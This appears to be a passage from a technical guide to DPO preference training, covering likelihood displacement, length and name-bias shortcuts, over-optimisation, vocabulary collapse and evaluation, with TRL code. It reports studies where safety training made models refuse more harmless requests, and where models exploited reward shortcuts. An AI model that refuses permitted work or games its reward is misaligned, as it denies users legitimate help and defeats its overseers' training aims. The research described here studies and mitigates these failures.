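The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more of the unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

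DPO was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it made them refuse less. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. These runs trained only for refusal, so the drop can't be explained by the compromise with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

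Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. Preferring one refusal to another resembles preferring "No" to "Never", and here too the probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, which in this case meant complying with the request. All the answers came from the model being trained, so on-policy data does not prevent the problem.

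### Why similar answers cause displacement

At each position, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list, *w*, and the token's score is the inner product of *w* and *h* (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). The model then turns the scores into probabilities. When each answer is a single token, a DPO step moves *h* in the direction *w<sub>c</sub>* − *w<sub>r</sub>*, the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. The score of any token *z* therefore changes in proportion to

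$$w_z \cdot (w_c - w_r).$$

Suppose each list has just one number, which measures how negative a word is. "No" has 2, "Never" has 3 and "Yes" has −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves *h* by 2 − 3 = −1, with these results:

| Token | *w* | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | −2 | 0.900 | 0.247 |
| "Never" | 3 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| "Yes" | −2 | +2 | 0.050 | 0.748 |

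The step made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also made the model's state less negative, which raised the probability of "Yes" the most. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and training changes *w* as well, but the same principle applies. When two answers are similar, the subtraction mostly cancels what they have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the chosen answer good.

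For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let *H<sub>c</sub>* be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and *H<sub>r</sub>* the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The theory covers only the immediate effect of a small step and treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one separately.

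The prediction held up when Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of the overlap. The researchers computed the gradients of both answers' log-probabilities for pairs in UltraFeedback, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. In 71.4% of pairs the two gradients pointed partly in the same direction, so a step that lowered the rejected answer's probability would also tend to lower the chosen one's.

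Very unlikely rejected answers can cause a different problem, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one token, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. For example, if the rejected token at some point in an answer has a probability of 0.001 and the other tokens have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.099, one unit step against the rejected token raises the top probability from 0.70 to 0.80, although the rejected token's own probability could fall by at most 0.001. Many such steps can make a model fall back on common words and phrases. On-policy pairs reduce the squeezing because their rejected answers are more likely to begin with. In the paper, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins also reduces it.

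### Longer runs and safety training

Once a chosen answer's probability starts to fall, it seldom recovers. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained a LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with a beta of 0.01 and four passes through the data. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass.

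The summaries also got worse. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Other effects of overtraining may have contributed, so the fall in probability was not necessarily the cause.

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (September 2026) found a different kind of damage from Razin's in a study of safety training. They trained eight open models with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant that uses labels showing whether each answer is safe. Both methods made the models much better at resisting harmful requests, but the models also refused more harmless ones and gave less helpful answers. In a Gemma 2 model whose training they tracked, the chosen answers became much less likely under both methods.

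So displacement accompanied too few refusals in one study and too many in the other. The training data may explain the difference, since most of Razin's pairs compared two refusals, while Cherednichenko and Klypa used a general safety dataset. Cherednichenko and Klypa's loss, Suan, penalises any change in either answer's probability and avoided most of these problems. But Suan also compares the two answers differently, so its success doesn't prove that displacement caused the excessive refusals.

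### Removing similar pairs

Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment using only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. This time the refusal rate rose, and it rose more than when they kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

The filter used a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages:

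$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}} = \bar h_c \cdot \bar h_r - \lVert \bar h_c \rVert^2.$$

If the chosen answer's average is (3, 1), a rejected answer with an average of (3, 0) gives a score of −1, and one with (0, 3) gives −7. The second pair is safer to train on. Averaging matters because the original score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so filtering on it would leave mostly pairs with longer chosen answers.

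TRL does not compute the score, but a short function can:

```python
import torch

def average_state(model, prompt_ids, answer_ids):
    ids = torch.tensor([prompt_ids + answer_ids], device=model.device)
    with torch.no_grad():
        output = model(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
    states = output.hidden_states[-1][0].float()
    return states[len(prompt_ids) - 1 : -1].mean(dim=0)

def ches(model, prompt_ids, chosen_ids, rejected_ids):
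    c = average_state(model, prompt_ids, chosen_ids)
    r = average_state(model, prompt_ids, rejected_ids)
    return (c @ r - c @ c).item()
```

The inputs are lists of token IDs, with the chat template already applied. `average_state` runs the model once and averages the last layer's hidden embeddings, using only the ones used to predict the answer's tokens. The first of these is at the last token of the prompt, which is why the code has `- 1`. `ches` applies the formula. Scores depend on the model, so they are useful for ranking the pairs in one dataset but not for comparing datasets scored by different models.

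Discarding 85% or more of the data is a serious drawback, and the refusal experiment was an extreme case. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following. When the answers fall into clear categories, a simpler filter may achieve most of the same benefit. In the refusal data, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores, so a developer could keep only those pairs.

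Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that similar pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, trains in the usual way on pairs whose answers clearly differ. For the other pairs, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into a single update. They report better benchmark results than existing methods on several families of models, but ComPO is much harder to set up than a filter.

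### Adding an SFT term

An SFT term rewards the policy directly for making the chosen answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

Meta used a term of this kind for Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA did so for its Nemotron models. In the refusal experiment, it stopped the refusal rate from falling, though filtering raised the rate further. TRL can combine the two losses:

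```python
settings = DPOConfig(
    output_dir="dpo-with-sft",
    loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"],
    loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0],
)
```

The right weight depends on whether the trainer sums the SFT loss over an answer's tokens or averages it. With a beta of 0.1, DPO initially pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength of 0.05. For a 200-token answer, an SFT weight of 1 adds 0.005 to that push if the trainer averages, or 1 if it sums. You can tell which it does from the first logged loss, which will be 0.69 plus a number usually below 5 if the trainer averages, and far higher if it sums. If it sums, a weight of about 0.05 is a better starting point than 1.

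The SFT term can make the model worse when the chosen answers are no better than the model's own, as in delta learning, because it trains the model to imitate them.

### DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024. It adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. With Δ for the gap between the two log-ratios, the loss is

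$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number *f* slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_c - f\,\hat r_r\big).$$

This weakens the push against the rejected answer. If the two answers were so similar that their gradients were identical, the two pushes would cancel in standard DPO, but DPO-Shift would still slightly raise the probability of both answers.

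The table compares the losses for the two policies at the start of this section. The SFT term here is a sum over tokens.

| Loss | Policy A (chosen answer more likely) | Policy B (chosen answer less likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO with an SFT term, λ = 0.05 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

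Yang and colleagues tested many values of *f* on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Lower values kept the chosen answers more likely but made the policy worse at ranking the pairs. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored from 1 to 10, Llama scored 6.51 with standard DPO, 6.74 with an *f* of 0.9 and 6.12 with an *f* of 0.5. For Qwen, no fixed value beat standard DPO's 6.88, but raising *f* gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04. These differences are small, and comparing the best of 16 DPO-Shift settings with standard DPO favours DPO-Shift.

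They also report a much lower perplexity for DPO-Shift on held-out chosen answers, 4.5 compared with 19.0. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so these figures correspond to mean probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05. This confirms that DPO-Shift reduces displacement, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's writing. Setting *f* above 1 is risky, because at 1.05 the Llama model soon produced unreadable text.

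TRL has no setting for DPO-Positive or DPO-Shift, so either one needs a custom `compute_loss` method.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence from which the DPO loss is derived. Let *t* be the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The KL divergence is the sum of π<sub>ref</sub> *f*(*t*) over all answers, with *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t*. With a different function *f*, an answer's implicit reward becomes β*f*′(*t*), where *f*′ is the derivative. Their method, SquaredPO, uses

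$$f(t) = \frac{(\log t)^2}{2}, \qquad \hat r = \beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}.$$

Dividing by *t* makes the reward drop steeply as an answer becomes less likely. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the chosen answer's probability stays the same. To reach a margin of 1.5, DPO has to lower the rejected answer's log-probability by 15, but SquaredPO has to lower it by only 2. With SquaredPO, the pair therefore loses its influence before training can make both answers less likely.

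The theoretical case for SquaredPO is weaker than its experimental results. Pipano and colleagues show that DPO's loss can also be derived from a penalty on only the answers in the dataset. For KL, that penalty is smallest at *t* = 0.37, when those answers have lost 63% of their probability. SquaredPO's is smallest at *t* = 1. However, subtracting *t* − 1 from *t* log *t* also moves the minimum to 1 and leaves the KL divergence and the DPO loss unchanged. The position of the minimum therefore can't explain why DPO causes displacement.

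In the summarisation experiment, only 4.21% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass of SquaredPO continued to do so. The model's win rate against the starting model was 50.8% after one pass and 51.0% after four, so SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model. After one pass, SquaredPO and DPO were nearly level on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings throughout, and SquaredPO might do better with settings chosen for it. On this evidence, its main benefit is protection against the effects of training for too long.

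TRL's `f_divergence_type` setting offers other divergences but not SquaredPO, and not all of them help. With `js_divergence`, policy A's margin would be 1.2 and policy B's 1.5, so the loss would be lower for policy B, which made the chosen answer less likely.

### When a fall in the logs needs action

Keeping the chosen answers as likely as possible is not a good goal in itself. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in models trained with 7 and 35 billion parameters, a higher probability for the chosen answers did not reliably produce better responses. Higher probability was associated with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower probability made the output more varied and often better.

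In TRL, the main figure to watch is `rewards/chosen`, preferably the `eval_` version. A negative value means the chosen answers are less likely than at the start, and the same value is more serious for shorter answers. With a beta of 0.1, a value of −0.5 means that each token is on average about 2.5% less likely in a 200-token answer, but 63% less likely in a 5-token answer.

TRL also logs `mean_token_accuracy`, the share of positions where the policy's most likely token matches the one in the chosen answer. If it falls along with `rewards/chosen`, other tokens are becoming more likely than the chosen ones at more positions.

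| Pattern in the log | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` settles slightly below zero | Usually harmless in general chat | Read some sample answers |
| `rewards/chosen` rises, then keeps falling while the margin grows | Training has gone on too long | Compare the checkpoint at the peak with the final one |
| `rewards/chosen` falls steeply from the start | Pairs too similar, or learning rate too high | Inspect the pairs and try a lower rate |
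| `rewards/chosen` and `mean_token_accuracy` both keep falling | Other answers are replacing the chosen ones | Pause the run and test the model |

*ACPO* (2026) shows the second pattern in a model trained on images and text. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, then dropped markedly after step 1,000.

Shi, Land and colleagues suggest two further warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in these tokens' entropy after an initial rise. The entropy rises as the chosen answers become less likely, because the ten probabilities become more even. It starts to fall when other tokens have become more likely than those in the chosen answers. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random. TRL's `entropy` metric covers the whole vocabulary, so tracking these signs takes extra code.

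None of these figures shows where the lost probability has gone. To find out, a developer can compare each chosen answer's log-probability before and after training, pick the 20 or so prompts with the largest falls, and read what the model now writes for them. This matters most when a small change in wording could reverse the meaning, as with refusals, yes-or-no questions and short factual answers. For safety training, developers need to count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, before and after.

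If the new answers are as good as the old ones, the fall doesn't need fixing. If they are worse, the easiest fix is to use an earlier checkpoint or train for fewer passes. The next step is to remove pairs whose answers are nearly the same, and then to add an SFT term if the chosen answers are good enough to imitate. A custom loss takes more work and is supported by less evidence, so it makes sense to try one only if these measures fail.

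## When the model learns length and other shortcuts

A reward model can pick up a flaw in its preference pairs, such as a tendency for the preferred answer to be longer, and reinforcement learning then exploits that flaw. DPO has the same weakness even though it trains no separate reward model. It fits its implicit reward to a limited set of pairs, and any mistake in that reward directly changes what the model writes.

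### What the pairs leave untested

A dataset of 10,000 pairs covers only 10,000 differences between answers. There are far more possible answers, so many different policies have the same loss. Some of these policies give high probability to answers that nobody has compared, as in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train a small network on one sequence, then trained it further on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

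Online training catches some of these errors because it scores what the model currently writes. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO, an online method, on a model that must follow a strict output format. With a low beta, DPO often broke the format on unfamiliar requests, while GRPO kept to it every time, even with no KL penalty.

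### Length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two sets of human preferences. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation data. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower betas gave longer answers.

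Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss shows how a small bias can grow this much. It raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency to the power 1/β. Suppose long answers make up 30% of the chosen answers, 27% of the rejected ones and 28.5% of the reference model's output, and the answers differ only in length. Long answers then rise to 35% of the policy's output with a β of 0.5, and to 63% with a β of 0.1.

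Summing log-ratios over tokens gives longer answers a further advantage. If every token's log-probability rises equally, the margin widens whenever the chosen answer is longer, so the loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing about quality. *Limite 1B* gives this as the reason for averaging over tokens instead. Averaging removes this advantage, but the policy can still learn to prefer longer answers if people preferred them in the data.

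Test pairs may not reveal the problem. When Park and colleagues measured the implicit reward on answers from the dataset, it had little or no relation to length. On answers written by the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. Rafailov and colleagues found the relation between length and reward strongest in the smallest models, and suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

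More recent models still show the effect, though less dramatically. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 human judgements. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 310 to 378 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

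The annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. The difference may arise because the summed loss itself also encourages longer responses, although Ferrara and colleagues did not test this explanation.

DPO can amplify other features much more. In another experiment, each answer ended with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race, and simulated annotators favoured some names. When two answers differed only in the name, the annotators chose the one with the favoured race's name about 67% of the time. The smaller model used each race's names about equally often before DPO, but used the favoured race's names 99% of the time afterwards.

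The simplest check for length is to generate answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint and compare their average length with the averages for the starting model's answers and the chosen answers. Ferrara and colleagues also compare the implicit reward's accuracy on test pairs that differ greatly in length with its accuracy on the other pairs. Much higher accuracy on the pairs that differ greatly in length suggests that the policy is using length to predict the label.

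### Correcting for a known feature

One remedy is to change the data so that length no longer predicts the label. The Olmo 3 developers did this for chat, which made their model somewhat worse at mathematics.

Other remedies change the loss. Park and colleagues subtract α times the answer's length from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big),$$

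where *m* is the usual margin and |*y*| is the number of tokens. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the extra term is 1. The pair's initial weight in training falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

With this penalty, a model trained at a low beta wrote answers about as long as those of an ordinary DPO model with a beta of 0.5. Its win rate was nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summarisation.

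The right α depends on how much the lengths in a dataset differ, so a value that works for short summaries may be far too strong for long chat answers. Ferrara and colleagues avoid choosing it by hand. Their method, BA-DPO, learns the size of the correction during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \theta(\delta_c - \delta_r)\big).$$

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θ is a number learned together with the policy. The table compares the methods on MultiPref. The accuracy gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs that differ in length minus its accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points.

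| Method | 0.5B model: tokens per answer | Accuracy gap | 8B model: tokens per answer | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| SamPO, an earlier length correction | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all annotators | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |

The length penalty removed most of the added length but overcorrected, leaving negative gaps. With an α of 0.02, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and its use of Markdown rose above DPO's level, so one shortcut had partly replaced another. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the accuracy gap. With the planted names, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

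BA-DPO corrects only the features that the developer specifies. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that you cannot tell from the labels whether annotators are biased towards a feature or the feature really makes answers better. By default, their method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model's answers, so the developer still has to decide whether that is the right amount.

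Other changes to the loss have had mixed results. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a loss that separates the effect of verbosity from that of content, and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalisation to a different variant of DPO clearly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Normalisation also lowers the effective beta, so it changes two things at once.

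### Over-optimisation

Correcting for length does not necessarily stop over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against one of these trained models, that model's score could keep rising while the original model's score fell.

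Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven betas each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with low betas often gave their best result after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

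The win rates roughly followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the set-up, and quality peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall in quality but not this exact formula. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

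Park and colleagues attribute DPO's early peak to length. In their dialogue experiment, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With the length penalty, the win rate kept improving over two passes. But on summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that the same penalty did not prevent the later decline and may have made it worse. Length is probably one of several causes.

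Beta offers less protection than its role in the RLHF objective suggests. Raheja and Pochhi note that PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training, whereas DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the KL divergence first rose and then fell as beta increased, so a given beta does not guarantee a given distance from the reference model. A developer who wants to limit that distance has to measure it on answers sampled from the policy.

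### Choosing when to stop

Newer models can also get worse with too much training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback and a beta of 0.1. The trained models' win rates against the starting models rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. They peaked much later than in the 2024 experiments, so no fixed number of passes is safe for every run.

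The loss on test pairs is a poor guide to when to stop training. In these runs, the checkpoint with the lowest test loss did not have the highest win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking pairs.

Developers can save checkpoints during training and test their answers afterwards. Barla and colleagues therefore go too far when they rule out early stopping because nobody can monitor answer quality during training. Their own evaluation took about 30 minutes per checkpoint for an 8-billion-parameter model, including the time to generate 805 answers and have an LLM judge them. A smaller set of prompts takes less time and is often enough to show a large decline. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the comparison should also account for length.

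Their alternative, PEPO, splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a separate adapter on each. When the model generates text, PEPO favours answers to which every adapter gives a high probability. Suppose three adapters give one answer probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.02, and another answer 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25. The first answer has the higher average, but PEPO favours the second because its lowest probability is 0.25, compared with 0.02 for the first. The 0.02 suggests that the first answer's high probabilities depend on which pairs an adapter was trained on.

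PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. At its best checkpoint, the Llama model won 76.1% of comparisons with its starting model, against 69.7% for DPO with an SFT term. But PEPO has to run all the adapters for every token. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so the result can't be used to start another training stage. Using too many adapters hurt performance, because each one learned from less data.

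### Loss of variety

A model can keep improving on a benchmark while its answers to each prompt become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change in this variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

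| Stage | Instruct model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −38 | −62 |
| DPO | −23 | −4 |
| Reinforcement learning | −5 | +4 |
| Variety remaining | 34 | 38 |

DPO removed far more variety from the Instruct model than from the thinking model, which had already lost most of its variety during SFT. The preference data also differed, so these results do not isolate the effect of the DPO loss.

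Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. Narrowing among the correct answers accounted for only 38% of the fall in variety on a set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, both finished models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, although their stories were much more alike than the base model's.

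Counting distinct words and phrases can miss a convergence in meaning. On the story prompts, the thinking model's wording became more varied even as its answers became more alike in meaning. To check for this convergence, a developer can sample ten or more answers to each of a few open-ended prompts, before and after training, and read them side by side. TRL's `entropy` metric can't replace this check because it measures the spread of next-token probabilities rather than how varied the ideas are.

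Changing how the model generates answers is unlikely to restore much variety. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off the thinking models' reasoning stage, accuracy fell but variety did not recover. They attribute the lost variety to the composition of the training data, so it may help to use chosen answers that come from several sources and take several good approaches.

### Vocabulary collapse

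In the most extreme loss of variety, a model repeats one token or word almost regardless of the prompt. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues produced this failure in *ECHO* (October 2026) while the usual preference metrics looked excellent. They trained models on 5,383 driving scenarios, each with four responses ranked by how serious their consequences would be. Their main loss compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token, without a reference model.

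After 504 updates, a Llama 2 model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen scenarios, but about 96% of the answers it generated had broken down, mostly into repetitions of the fragment "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed similarly within six times that amount of training.

Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift in the model's hidden embeddings. Training added nearly the same vector to the embeddings at every position, in both chosen and rejected answers. The shift lowered both answers' average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A loss that depends on the difference therefore does little to stop the shift from growing.

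The shift changes a token's score by the inner product of *b* and the token's own list of numbers, so it can raise one token far more than the rest. Let *m* be the base model's lead for its favourite token over some unlikely token, and let *g* be the amount by which the shift raises the unlikely token relative to the favourite. The shift alone puts the unlikely token first when

$$\frac{g}{m} > 1.$$

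If the most likely token leads the unlikely one by 20, a gain of 15 leaves the unlikely token still behind, but a gain of 25 puts it first. If this happens at most positions, the model may keep repeating that token.

Several experiments support this shift as the cause of the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on a collapsed model's scores cut the share of broken answers on 60 test prompts from 100% to 0%.

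Standard DPO avoided the collapse. The difference depends on how large a gap the loss keeps demanding between the two answers. Li and colleagues put the stopping point at a margin of 5, where a pair's gradient has fallen to about 1% of its initial size. The corresponding gap per token is

$$\frac{5}{\beta}\ \text{for averaged log-probabilities}, \qquad \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|}\ \text{for summed ones}.$$

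The table shows results for Llama 2 7B trained on UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model judged the win rates.

| Loss | Gap per token | Relative training length | Broken answers | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, β = 0.12, no reference model | 42 | 1 | 99% | 25% |
| Averaged, β = 0.12, with reference model | 42 | 1 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 1 | 0.7% | 10% |
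| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 3 | 80% | 7% |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3% | 68% |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1% | 66% |

The loss in the second row is almost the same as TRL's `sigmoid_norm`, so that row shows how much damage `sigmoid_norm` could do if `beta` stays at its default of 0.1. With the usual beta of 5, the gap per token is only 1. Lower betas also raise the gap for standard DPO. At a beta of 0.01 and the dataset's average length of 182 tokens, standard DPO's gap per token is 2.7, slightly above SimPO's.

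These runs started from base models, whereas most DPO runs start after SFT. When Li and colleagues ran SimPO from an SFT model, no single token dominated the output, even after three times the usual training. But the model's win rate fell from 63% to 34%, so a model can deteriorate badly without collapsing. Most of the results also come from a single run per setting.

Li and colleagues prevented the collapse in four base models by excluding the shift from part of the loss and penalising its size or its effect on token scores. Their method had little effect on ranking accuracy but requires custom training code. On the driving data, DPO-Positive and an SFT term still left more than 70% of the displaced probability on one token. With the SFT term, however, only 2% of sampled answers broke down.

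In seven of the nine models they tracked closely, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the shift raised most, in one case 1,200 updates before the collapse. This function lists those tokens, using `average_state` from the previous section:

```python
def raised_tokens(start, tuned, tokenizer, examples, k=8):
    shift = sum(average_state(tuned, p, a) - average_state(start, p, a)
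                for p, a in examples) / len(examples)
    vectors = start.get_output_embeddings().weight.detach().float()
    top = (vectors @ shift).topk(k)
    return [(tokenizer.decode([i]), round(v, 1))
            for i, v in zip(top.indices.tolist(), top.values.tolist())]
```

`examples` is a list of prompts and rejected answers as token IDs, and both models must be on the same device. In Li's experiments, ordinary SFT raised no token's score by more than 3.4, while SimPO runs from base models reached about 18 after extended training. A rare token with a large and growing score is a reason to stop and read some samples.

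### Choosing a remedy

Changes to the data or the loss usually target a known shortcut. Stopping training earlier also limits shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but it gives the model less time to learn the intended preference. For an ordinary DPO run, it makes sense to compare checkpoints first and change the data or loss only if even the best checkpoint has a clear fault.

| Sign | Remedy | Acts on | Cost |
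|---|---|---|---|
| Answers much longer than the chosen ones | Keep pairs of similar length | Data | Fewer pairs, and possibly worse results on tasks that need long answers |
| A known feature still predicts the labels | Length penalty or BA-DPO | Loss | Custom code, and a fixed penalty can overcorrect |
| Later checkpoints lose to earlier ones | Use the best checkpoint | Stopping time | Generating and judging answers from each checkpoint |
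| Answers to the same prompt become too alike | Add chosen answers from more sources | Data | More collection and checking |
| One token starts to dominate | Raise beta, or return to the standard summed loss | Loss | A new run, and possibly a weaker preference |

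## Checking whether the tuned model is better

The checks that take the least effort come first. The training log shows which runs have clearly failed. Side-by-side comparisons show whether judges prefer a checkpoint's answers to the starting model's, and regression tests show whether training has damaged other abilities. Reading samples can reveal faults that the tests don't measure.

### Why the training metrics are not enough

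TRL's `rewards/accuracies`, measured on held-out pairs, shows whether the policy has learned a preference that carries over to new prompts. But both answers in each pair come from the dataset, so the metric doesn't measure the policy's own answers.

Reward accuracy doesn't show which of the two answers the policy is more likely to write. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measure this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Most of the DPO and RLHF models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets.

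The starting model explains much of this. Let *c* be the rejected answer's lead in log-probability under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c), \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}.$$

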